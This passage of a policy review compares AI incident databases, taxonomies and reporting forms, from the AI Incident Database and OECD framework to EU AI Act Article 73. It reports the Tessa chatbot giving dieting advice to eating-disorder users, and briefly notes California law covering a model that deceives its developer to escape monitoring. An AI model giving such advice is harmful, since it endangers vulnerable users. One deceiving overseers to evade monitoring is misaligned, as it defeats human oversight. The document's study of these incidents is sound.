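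*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Near misses therefore count, and the editors do not have to establish that an allegation is true.

The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). By mid-November its highest incident number was 1828, though that is not necessarily the number of incidents. The OECD's news monitor, which covers hazards as well as incidents, lists about 18,935 entries, roughly ten times the database's highest incident number.

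Neither total measures how often AI causes harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that the database relies almost entirely on English-language media and that a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incident numbers added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton, one of the editors, noticed some manipulated election videos and went back through the local press. Foreign readers would otherwise have missed most of these cases, but a chart of incidents by country would mostly reflect where Atherton searched.

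### Why there is no official taxonomy

The Partnership on AI, which launched the database, had both technology companies and non-profits on its board, and they often disagreed. McGregor describes a failed attempt to endorse a Google competition for reducing bias in image recognition. Members could not agree on whether anyone should improve computer vision for use on people at all. Incidents in the database had no titles at first, partly because members would have struggled to agree on them.

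A single taxonomy would have required much more agreement than a title. In the Boeing case, for example, people disagree about how much the technology or the humans were to blame. McGregor therefore let each group manage its own set of labels, and users can combine these sets when they search. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) also defends this choice on principle, because reasonable people can have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently.

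A non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs the database. It requires some quality and completeness before it accepts a taxonomy, but each contributor is responsible for its own, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*. The list currently has three entries: Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), the CSET harm taxonomy, and the taxonomies of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published AI risks.

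### Goals, Methods and Failures

GMF is the only one of the three that tries to identify technical causes. Coders record what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. They mark each label "known" if they are almost certain of it and "potential" if they think it probable, and they attach the passages that support it.

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the method in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* with a case in which Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. The news stories made the goal, translation, obvious and also mentioned neural networks. To find the cause, the coders looked at earlier translation incidents and drew on expert knowledge of Arabic, which has many dialects. They attributed the failure to limited training data and distributional bias, meaning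 unrepresentative training examples.

These are sensible guesses, but nobody had investigated Facebook's system. A wrong guess can also spread, because coders consult earlier labels when they choose new ones. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential", and the coders listed an average of 3.8 technical failures per incident. The two confidence labels still improve on the device codes and HFACS, where a reader usually can't tell an established cause from a likely one.

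### The CSET harm taxonomy

CSET's first taxonomy, from 2021, covered every incident then in the database and had a single scale for overall severity. According to the AI Incident Database, "moderate" harm included non-fatal injuries and material effects on people's finances or civil liberties. Coders therefore had to compare the severity of different kinds of harm, such as a broken leg and a wrongful arrest.

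The revised version begins with a stricter test for AI harm. Someone or something must have experienced a harm event or a "harm issue" (a harm that may yet occur), and the event or issue must be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Coders distinguish tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. Two people code each incident independently, and others then review the result.

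Incidents met this definition more often in some sectors than in others. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 21 of 28 transport incidents (75%) met it, compared with 7 of 15 in health and social work (47%). The numbers are small, but using one definition of harm for every sector may change which sectors appear to have the most problems.

### The MIT taxonomies

Researchers at MIT designed their taxonomies to sort predictions about AI risk, and later applied them to incidents. The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains under seven broad headings, such as misinformation and malicious use. The causal taxonomy's three fields record whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

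The causal taxonomy is easy to apply but explains very little. In the hypothetical example in the first section, new scanners caused errors in a hospital's model and low sun dazzled a car's camera. Both incidents would have the same codes (AI, unintentional, post-deployment), so a reader could not recover the cause, and the taxonomy fails the third test. It is better at separating accidents from misuse. The AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as "unintentional", 416 as "intentional" and 12 as "other".

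### One chatbot under every taxonomy

In Incident 545, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, announced in 2023 that it would replace its human helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa. It took Tessa offline less than a week later, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023). Tessa had recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat, all of which can make an eating disorder worse. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that the charity at first dismissed an advocate's complaint, then deleted its denial when evidence supported the complaint.

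Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* describes how Alexis Conason, a therapist who treats eating disorders, tested the chatbot Tessa by asking it the kind of questions that patients ask. Tessa gave Conason tips on dieting. Conason commented that a chatbot's scripts can only be as good as the person who supplies them.

The next table applies each taxonomy's published definitions to these facts. The database's own coders may have chosen differently.

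| Taxonomy | Codes that fit | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: chatbot (known). Technology: conditional logic or transformer (potential). Failure: perhaps generalization failure (potential) | Which other chatbots have failed |
| CSET, first version | Severity: moderate, if users were nearly injured | Roughly how serious it was |
| CSET, revised | Sector: health and social work. Autonomy: level 1, no human oversight at the time. Harm: uncertain | Nobody was checking the replies |
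| MIT causal | AI; unintentional; post-deployment | It was not an attack |
| MIT domain | Misinformation, or AI system safety, failures and limitations | The general kind of risk |

The GMF codes depend on how Tessa worked, which the news stories leave unclear. "Conditional logic" means rules written in advance, which would fit Conason's comment about scripts. "Transformer" would fit if Tessa generated its own text. NEDA's statement referred to "the current version" of Tessa, so the software may also have changed recently. NEDA would have to rewrite the scripts in the first case, restrict the model in the second and perhaps just reverse the update in the third.

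Under the revised CSET taxonomy, this may not count as AI harm. Conason was testing Tessa, and her test harmed no one. Another user, Maxwell, told Upworthy Science that following similar medical advice in childhood had triggered an eating disorder. That shows the advice was dangerous, but not that Tessa harmed anyone. A coder might also decide that Tessa was not an AI system if it only repeated scripts.

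No row records that NEDA planned to replace its staff with the chatbot or that it dismissed the first warning. HFACS has a category, failure to correct a known problem, that covers the dismissed warning. A bank that wanted to replace its call centre with a chatbot would have to read the news stories to learn the lesson of NEDA's experience, which is probably to keep some staff on for the first few months and take early complaints seriously.

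### What editors learned

When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database, it had more than 750 incidents. Of these, 214 (about 29%) had codes from the revised CSET taxonomy and 188 (about 25%) had GMF codes. If the two groups of coders had picked their incidents independently, only about 54 incidents would have had both, leaving very few cases for a researcher who wanted to know which technical failures cause which kinds of harm.

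Paeth and colleagues describe four difficulties, and better categories would solve few of them.

- *Time.* Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm's role began or when the harm ended, since some families lost their children to foster care.
- *Repetition.* A translation program can make the same offensive mistake for many users. The editors have to decide whether this is one incident or thousands. They have proposed recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident.
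- *Harm to society.* YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed.
- *Missing facts.* Reporters seldom know how a system worked, and sometimes nobody can find out because the logs are gone.

The second difficulty makes sectors hard to compare. If hospitals count incidents by patient and banks count them by faulty program, their totals will differ widely under any taxonomy.

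Coders also continued to disagree, even after CSET revised its definitions and examples several times and added simple questions to focus the coders' attention, such as whether physical objects were involved. These changes reduced the variation, and Paeth and colleagues think personal and cultural experience explains part of what remained. They report no kappa that could be compared with the other cases.

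GMF also has little to offer for the many incidents that involve no technical failure. A program that makes a convincing fake video for a fraudster, for example, is working properly. Of the 148 new incident numbers in Atherton's list, 64 (43%) come under scams, political influence or sexual imagery, and most of these involve people deliberately misusing AI. Victims of such misuse probably need help from the police or a social media company more than from an engineer.

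### What researchers learned without investigations

Richards and colleagues accept that the database has not given developers the technical lessons its founder hoped for, because news stories contain too little detail. They mention one exception, Macrae's study of the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in that crash using official investigation reports, which hardly any other incident has.

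One group of researchers studied how people react to AI failures. They analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and devised eight new categories of victim, including users, employees and members of the public who could not avoid the system. The public were among the victims in 39% of incidents and users in 35%. The eight categories are useful evidence for keeping several taxonomies, because the researchers could use existing incidents to study a new question without anyone's permission.

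The tagged responses suggest that companies do not answer for a failure more often when everyone knows who is responsible. Incidents in which one organization had both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a response.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because only 48 incidents had a response and the editors used the tag loosely. They meant it for official statements by developers and deployers, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged reports were something else, such as victims' complaints or quotations that journalists had obtained. The high figure for unknown developers mostly reflects public anger at deepfakes. It also shows how a tag's meaning can change as editors apply it.

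CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* draws on the collection to conclude that harm arises in many ways and that policies aimed only at models could miss failures of human oversight. The Baltimore and NEDA cases support this. The report's claim that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities is harder to accept, because estimating risk requires knowing how often people use each system, and press reports do not provide that. On the second test, the database illustrates known problems well, but there is no clear example of a hazard that somebody discovered because incidents from different sectors were collected together.

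### Coding by language model

Students and volunteers could not keep up with the database, so Simon Mylius built a program that uses a language model to classify every incident, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). The model first summarizes the news stories, lists the harms and chooses categories from the MIT taxonomies. It then rates the severity of each harm from the list alone, because commentary in the news stories had led to wrong ratings. The program saves a short reason for each decision, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

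The results appear in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten come from CSET's work, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. The three newer types are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Psychological harm is the most obvious category for incident 545, so a classification made before that type was added would have missed the main danger. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the ratings do not distinguish a small harm from none.

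According to the tracker's website, the program agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That can be a modest standard. In MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers coded 10 incidents independently and then settled on a joint answer. Before the discussion, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close ratings and penalizes a gap of three levels nine times as heavily as a gap of one. Most of the 100 severity ratings were probably negligible, since few incidents cause ten types of harm, which could have lowered the figure.

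The test also favours the models. It compared each model's answers with the reviewers' joint answer, from which they had removed some of their own mistakes. The human figure compares two uncorrected sets of answers. The models did worst on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less often than chance would predict. The researchers then clarified the instructions, and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human figure on all five taxonomies. But they tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to write them, and covered only the original 10 types of harm.

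Comparing the labels that several models assign is one way to find doubtful cases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 kinds of language-model vulnerability, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that an incident is ambiguous. The models could also mark an incident as out of scope, which is the right label for a biased hiring tool with no such vulnerability. GMF could use a similar option for deepfakes. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

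### Whether cheap reclassification makes a fixed scheme unnecessary

Mylius argues that language models can join collections that used different taxonomies by recoding all the reports under one scheme. This weakens a major argument for choosing a single taxonomy early, that records coded differently will never be comparable. Recoding also helps when a taxonomy changes. When the tracker's developers added psychological harm to its taxonomy, they could apply it to old incidents as well as new ones, whereas a change to MedDRA can disrupt a count that runs across several versions.

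Recoding by hand may not take very long. Pittaras and McGregor found that a person needs three to five minutes per incident once the right labels exist. At that rate, one coder could go through 1,828 incidents in 91 to 152 hours, or about a month of full-time work at most. Language models make a bigger difference for collections with millions of reports, and for people who want a new classification for every question. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) takes the second approach and starts from the question somebody wants to monitor. Its comparison of a model with human coders was small and used one model, run once.

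Recoding cannot supply a cause that the original report left out. On 9 November 2026 a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city's notice, which became incident 1825, listed the cause as unknown and under investigation. A language model can code the sector, the date and the lack of injuries from this notice. It could also produce a plausible cause, such as poor detection of obstacles, which would be worse than a blank because it would look like data. When the city publishes its findings, somebody has to add them to the record before anyone can code the cause under any taxonomy.

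The same applies to the software's version and its number of users. Because recoding takes little effort, there is good reason to worry less about the codes and more about the report form and the narrative. Recoding also creates a new problem, since a different model or a reworded instruction can change the counts. In the MIT test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, while the least consistent model did so 69% of the time. Anyone who publishes a trend would need to code all the years with the same model and instructions.

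### Different definitions and different taxonomies

As the first section described, Sidhu and colleagues think that taxonomies can coexist but definitions must eventually be reconciled. Incident 545, for example, can be filed under both "chatbot" and "misinformation" without conflict, which helps two kinds of reader find it. But whether it counts as an incident at all depends on the definition. The database's definition includes near harm, so the case belongs there even if only testers saw the advice, whereas the OECD's definition requires that somebody actually came to harm.

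This difference is a bigger problem for a company with a legal duty to report than for a public database. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of California's law on frontier models, which in some circumstances covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. A company that also operates in the EU, where mainly actual harm counts, may have to report the same event in California but not in the EU.

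The distinction is less clear when a law attaches duties to categories. The EU's AI Act sets different reporting deadlines for different kinds of harm, so companies and regulators need to agree on those categories as much as on the definition.

Coders can add new technology labels to GMF as they need them, which partly avoids the build-up of "other" that Sidhu and colleagues warn about. But the labels still reflect the database's age. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "convolutional neural network", an older design used mainly for images, is the known technology in 47 incidents, while "transformer" appears among the most common labels only as a potential technology. Old incidents also don't get new labels unless somebody recodes them. Categories of harm should last longer, since people will still suffer financial losses and injuries whatever design comes next, although the late addition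 of psychological harm shows that these categories need revising too.

The main objection to having several taxonomies is that nobody can compare the data. Mylius told TIME that the database's lack of a comprehensive structure makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets". Sidhu and colleagues partly agree, saying that analyzing many incidents together requires a common taxonomy. A database with several taxonomies can still meet that requirement, because each comparison needs one taxonomy that covers all the incidents in it, but different comparisons can use different ones. The low coverage of GMF and CSET has probably hindered comparison more than the number of taxonomies has.

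Applying several taxonomies to one collection works for the AI Incident Database because its reports are public and anyone can reclassify them. Hospitals and banks often cannot share their incident narratives, which may contain patients' records or customers' account details. A central office that receives only codes from them cannot reclassify the incidents, so the sectors would have to agree on at least some of those codes in advance.

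## The OECD common framework: one report form for all sectors

The OECD's common reporting framework, a form with 29 fields, is the main proposal for fields that all sectors would agree on in advance. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, present it as a benchmark for all countries and sectors, which governments could use alongside their own rules. They want countries to agree on it before setting up separate schemes, because they expect aligning the schemes later to be expensive. This argument is stronger for the fields than for the codes, because language models can now recode old reports cheaply.

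The form relies on two definitions that the OECD published in May 2024. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can affect people's health, the operation of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

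The OECD counts near misses as hazards. CSET's 2025 list of components for mandatory reports, by Dixon and Frase, adopts the OECD's definition of an incident but separates near misses from hazards. A self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction is a near miss, while releasing an untested system to the public is a hazard. CSET would make companies report the near miss but generally not the hazard, since reports of every unsafe condition could overwhelm the authority. A regulator using the OECD form could not apply this rule from the codes alone, because both events would come under "hazard" or "serious hazard".

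### From 88 criteria to 29

Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible fields from the AI Incident Database and three OECD sources: the organisation's classification of AI systems, portal on product recalls and monitor of AI incidents in the news. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four sources, such as the country and the affected groups, and added 19 that they thought filled important gaps. Any field that appeared in three sources had to be in at least two of the OECD's, so its recurrence partly reflects what the OECD usually records.

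| Group | Candidates | Kept | Examples of fields kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title; date; name and version of the system |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity; harm type |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Affected groups; effects on human rights |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Link to the model; usage rights |
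| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident |

The selection removed 21 of the 25 candidates about data and models. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a patient or a bank customer will not know how a company trained its model. But an investigator would have to get most of the technical details elsewhere.

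Of the 29 fields, six are free text, 12 are choices from a list, and six are checkboxes, most with space for a short explanation. Four combine text with choices, links or uploaded files, and one is a date.

Only seven fields on the OECD form are mandatory: the title, the description, supporting material, information about the submitter, how the AI system relates to the incident, severity, and harm type. The basic version of WHO's minimal model is about as short, but it includes the time and place. The OECD form makes the date, country, industry, and name and version of the system optional. Authorities can make more fields mandatory, but if each chooses different ones, only the original seven will reliably appear in all their records.

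### One fault in a hospital and a bank

The hypothetical fault from the first section, an update that makes a language model drop the word "not" from summaries, shows how the form would work. A hospital and a bank use different products built on the same model. At the hospital, a summary of a patient's notes turns "should not take ibuprofen" into "should take ibuprofen". A doctor prescribes the drug, and the patient spends four nights in hospital with a bleeding ulcer. At the bank, "has not missed payments" becomes "has missed payments". The bank refuses a mortgage, and the applicant loses €5,000 in fees.

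| Field | Hospital | Bank | Effect on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the incident | Direct cause; overreliance and intentional misuse | The same two | Comparable |
| Severity | Serious incident | Incident | Comparable if both sectors set the same threshold |
| Harm type | Physical | Economic/property | Loses the ulcer and the refused mortgage |
| Affected group | Other: patient | Consumer | No option for patients |
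| Industry | Human health | Financial services | Separates the two |
| Business function | Other: prescribing | Other: lending | No option for either |
| Name and version | WardNote 4.1 | LoanBrief 7 | Hides the shared model |
| Link to the AI model | Yes: left out a warning | Yes: reversed the payment history | Could reveal the shared fault |
| Task | Content generation | Content generation | Comparable |
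| Autonomy | Low, with a human in the loop | The same | Comparable |

The matching codes are too general to link these two reports. A report about a lawyer's chatbot that invented a court case could have the same codes for task, autonomy and relation to the incident. The best evidence of the shared fault is in the free text, but a reader still has to notice that a missing warning and a reversed payment history are the same mistake. If the two reporters filled in only the mandatory fields, no code would show that either incident involved a summary.

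A single form leaves out different details in each sector. A hospital pharmacist would want to know the dose, the patient's other medicines and whether the prescribing software gave a warning. A bank supervisor would ask how many other applicants the bank had refused and whether it gave them a reason. Reporters can include these details in the description, but nothing prompts them to.

The OECD form has no separate field for the underlying model. Sidhu and colleagues, however, propose a reporting template that requires the model's name and version, in fields that reporters can repeat for each system involved. A hospital might have to ask its supplier which model the product uses, but that is easier than finding out why the model failed.

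### When to ask about cause

The OECD form has six options for how an AI system relates to an incident. Three are direct: the system was the main cause, contributed to the incident, or failed to act when it should have. The three indirect options are human error, failure to comply with the law, and one that covers both overreliance and intentional misuse. Reporters can choose several and explain each one.

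The form has a single option for overreliance and intentional misuse, so the case of the doctor who trusted the summary gets the same code as a deliberate fraud. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who lost €830,000 to a fraudster who posed as Brad Pitt using AI-generated images and videos. The form can at least record such a case, which the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy handles badly, but a count by this code would combine overreliance with fraud.

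The direct and indirect options also overlap. In the OECD's examples, a car that misreads road signals is a direct cause, while a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data has made a human error. If the flawed data made the car misread the signals, both answers are correct. Allowing several answers means reporters don't have to choose between them, but one reporter might select only the direct cause while another also selects human error.

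CSET divides causes into technical factors, such as a malfunction or poisoned data, and other factors, such as weak governance or misuse. One stated aim is to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm, but the division does not quite do this, because the technical factors include data poisoning, which is deliberate, and the other factors include weak governance, which usually isn't intentional. CSET's *Key Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”* describes a later scheme with six mechanisms, grouped by whether the harm was intentional.

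The European Commission's template leaves most of the causal analysis to the final report, which gives the root cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the first report has only two short questions about the cause: "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?"

| Design | What reporters provide about cause | The hospital's likely answer on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Six kinds of relation, plus checkboxes for wrongful use, training data, the model and interacting systems | Direct cause; overreliance and intentional misuse |
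| CSET | Technical and other factors, plus documents on the system, model and data | Malfunction; lack of safeguards; documents from the supplier |
| European Commission | Two short answers, then a root cause in the final report | The summary reversed a warning; cause unknown, perhaps the last update |

The Commission's approach would probably produce the most honest record on the first day, because reporters are not pressed for causes they may not know. They can add the cause after an investigation, as with the medical device codes. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that open questions with little guidance can produce uninformative reports if nobody investigates further.

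Final reports in free text would also be hard to count. Their own template combines the approaches. Reporters describe the suspected factors and choose from a list that includes "unknown", then correct the record in follow-up reports under the same identifier. Reporters can also mark dates and numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. The OECD form requires reporters to state the AI system's relation to the incident but has no "unknown" option for it, so an uncertain reporter has to guess or write something under "other".

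The three designs also differ in how they identify the system. The Commission wants the system's EU database number, serial number and software version, which would help a regulator find other copies of it. CSET wants technical documents from the developer, while the OECD has more fields on how people were using the system. Sidhu and colleagues attribute this variation to disagreement about whether a report should explain an incident or only show that somebody needs to investigate it.

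### Sector proposals and a common minimum

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) warns that separate rules for each sector or US state will probably produce data too inconsistent for statistics. It draws partly on evidence from American health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

The paper proposes a "federated" framework, in which a central authority sets minimum requirements and other bodies adapt them. Companies would have to report certain incidents, while voluntary reports and reports from the public would cover others. An independent agency would investigate the most significant ones. Despite its title, the paper argues for a common core with sector extensions as well as a mix of reporting channels.

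A common minimum set of fields is useful because existing databases are hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene's *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection, and found only six compatible fields. AIAAIC recorded the sector and country, while the AI Incident Database recorded who was harmed. An analyst who wanted to use both to find out which groups AI had harmed in banking would have to go back to the original reports.

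In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose a common core of 30 fields for all sectors, including the application's version and eight kinds of harm. They then add a taxonomy for networks such as telecoms and power grids. A regulator could use it to record that an incident affected a mobile base station or a smart meter. On the OECD form, those details would go in the description.

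The infrastructure taxonomy also has gaps. It lists only four causes: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related error. None clearly fits model drift, in which a model gets worse as conditions change. The taxonomy lists "predictive maintenance failure" as a type of incident too, so coders may record the same fact twice. The paper reports no test of whether different coders would classify incidents the same way.

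Model drift is central to Agarwal and Nene's later paper on telecoms, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025). It proposes a definition and a typology of AI incidents for India, which has no general AI law. Operators would report serious AI failures under existing telecoms rules. The definition builds on the OECD's and the EU's but also covers worse service and the introduction of bias or "unpredictable outcomes" into automated processes.

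They argue that the existing definitions would miss a network that slowly deteriorates or gives some customers worse service. This criticism fits the EU's definition better, since the EU requires a "serious and irreversible disruption" of infrastructure and the OECD requires only a disruption. Their alternative may be too broad, because almost any model update could introduce an unpredictable outcome. A telecoms regulator could still use the OECD form and mark events that caused no harm as hazards. Otherwise, telecoms would appear to have far more incidents than other sectors simply because its definition is broader.

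The financial proposal comes closest to replacing the common core. In *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) searched regulators' websites for incidents since 2010 and found 20 trading errors they attributed to AI. None appeared in the four AI incident databases they checked. Firms usually report such errors to regulators in confidence, so a database built from news stories will miss most of them.

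Under the proposal, regulators would fill in 15 mandatory fields when AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5% or pushed trading volume more than 20% above or below its 30-day average. Most fields are percentages or codes, such as the share of purchases that AI systems made and whether a safety mechanism activated. The form has no field for a narrative or for the cause. Gupta and colleagues also leave out dates so that readers cannot work out which firm was involved.

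Omitting the dates makes related incidents harder to connect, which defeats part of the purpose. The paper's main example is the fall in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024, which an IMF official suggested AI trading may have influenced. The database would hold one record for Asia and another for the Americas, and readers could not tell that both described the same day. Regulators could avoid this by sharing dates with each other but withholding them from the public.

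The test of the database is weak too. Gupta and colleagues used 2,999 synthetic records modelled on the 20 real cases, and found that the type of AI system affected trading more than the region did. That result may reflect how the software generated the records more than how markets behave. The proposal also covers only trading, so the refused mortgage would need another form even though it happened in a bank. A supervisor responsible for both would have two sets of AI incidents with almost no fields in common, which is the problem CSET predicted.

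These proposals support a small common core alongside specialist fields. Trading supervisors need volumes and prices, and telecoms regulators need to know which part of the network failed. Both could add these details to a common set of fields covering the date, the system version, a description and whether harm occurred. Secrecy is a better reason for a separate financial system than technical differences are, but it justifies restricting who sees the common fields more than omitting them.

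### Who uses the framework

The OECD itself is the clearest user of the framework. In their July 2026 review, Sidhu and colleagues name no national authority that collects reports on the form, and they call the lack of standardized monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap. The European Commission has its own template, although one of its officials co-chaired the OECD expert group behind the framework. Parts of the OECD's work have spread more easily than the whole form. CSET, for example, adopted the seven types of harm and the definition of an incident.

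The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor fills in some of the fields from news stories. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as it stood in September 2025. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. Language models then identify which events are AI incidents or hazards. Another model uses the top three articles on each event to fill in details such as the country, industry, harm type and severity.

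The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. If the city of Toyooka published the cause of its self-driving bus crash a month later, the monitor might record a second crash and leave the cause out of the first entry. The OECD was developing a way for people to submit reports on the common form, which would help if submitters could also correct old entries.

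Trends from the monitor need the same caution as other counts of news stories. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the monitor, reports that the number of incidents is rising but their share of all AI-related news events is stable. This could mean that AI is causing more harm as more people use it, or that journalists are writing more about AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks. The form's 29 fields do not include these themes, so the OECD needed another classification for this analysis.

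### What has and has not been tested

Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the form, but their paper gives no figures on how often two people would fill it in the same way for the same incident. Results from other schemes suggest that people would agree more often on harm type than on severity or cause.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) suggests that any form designed for separate events will miss some harms. The paper sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored cyberattack, which had a clear beginning and severe effects, but less well for harms that build up from many small events, such as sexual deepfakes.

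Grouping the small events helped. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from EU rules that already require financial firms to combine related computer incidents with the same root cause.

Some harms don't occur as separate events that can be grouped. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The OECD's definition might cover this as a "circumstance", but nobody could say when it began or how many reports to file. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the usual rate of such harms and raising an alarm when the rate changes abnormally, much as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would have to agree on what to measure and supply the figures regularly, even if nobody filed an incident report.

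## The EU AI Act: one definition, with separate reporting for regulated sectors

The OECD wants every sector to use the same reporting form. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident the same way for every sector, but lets regulated sectors report most incidents through separate channels.

### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. Providers, the organizations that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and running infrastructure (Annex III).

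The European Union's *Article 73* (2024) sets the reporting deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the organization using the system learns of the incident.

| Point in Article 3(49) | Harm | Report due within |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| (b) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
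| (c) | Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 for a "widespread infringement" across several countries |
| (d) | Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

These are all outcome codes. The provider may send an incomplete report first and look for the cause afterwards. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule protects logs and software versions, which investigators of AI incidents often lack.

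The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has broadly criticized the definition's vague terms. The European Commission has tried to clarify them in draft guidance, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarizes. Under the draft, a hospital stay counts as serious harm to health, and property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. AI can also cause harm indirectly, for example when it misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

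A breach of fundamental rights must be reported only if it is serious and affects many people. A credit-scoring system that excludes a whole neighbourhood would count, but a bank's software rejecting one applicant because of their name would not. This threshold prevents large numbers of minor reports. It also means that someone must find the pattern before a report is due, although the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists helping authorities find harmful patterns early as one aim of reporting.

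### What regulated sectors report

Article 73 has two exemptions. Paragraph 9 covers Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. Freshfields' examples include NIS2, on cybersecurity, and DORA, on the digital resilience of financial firms. Paragraph 10 covers medical devices and laboratory tests. In both cases, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

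Article 2 contains a much larger exemption. Article 73 does not apply at all to AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, moved machinery into this group. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect Article 73.

| System | Injury, disruption or damage | Breach of fundamental rights |
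|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool from a company with no equivalent duties | AI Act | AI Act |
| Power-grid software from an operator covered by NIS2 | NIS2 | AI Act |
| Medical device | Medical device law | AI Act |
| Car or industrial machine | Sector law | Sector law, if it covers such breaches |

Whether paragraph 9 applies depends on the provider as well as on what the system does. Suppose a grid operator and a software company each build a program that balances electricity supply, and each program causes a blackout that wrecks a substation. If NIS2 covers only the operator, the operator would report its blackout under NIS2 and the software company would report the other under the AI Act, so two nearly identical failures would be in different collections.

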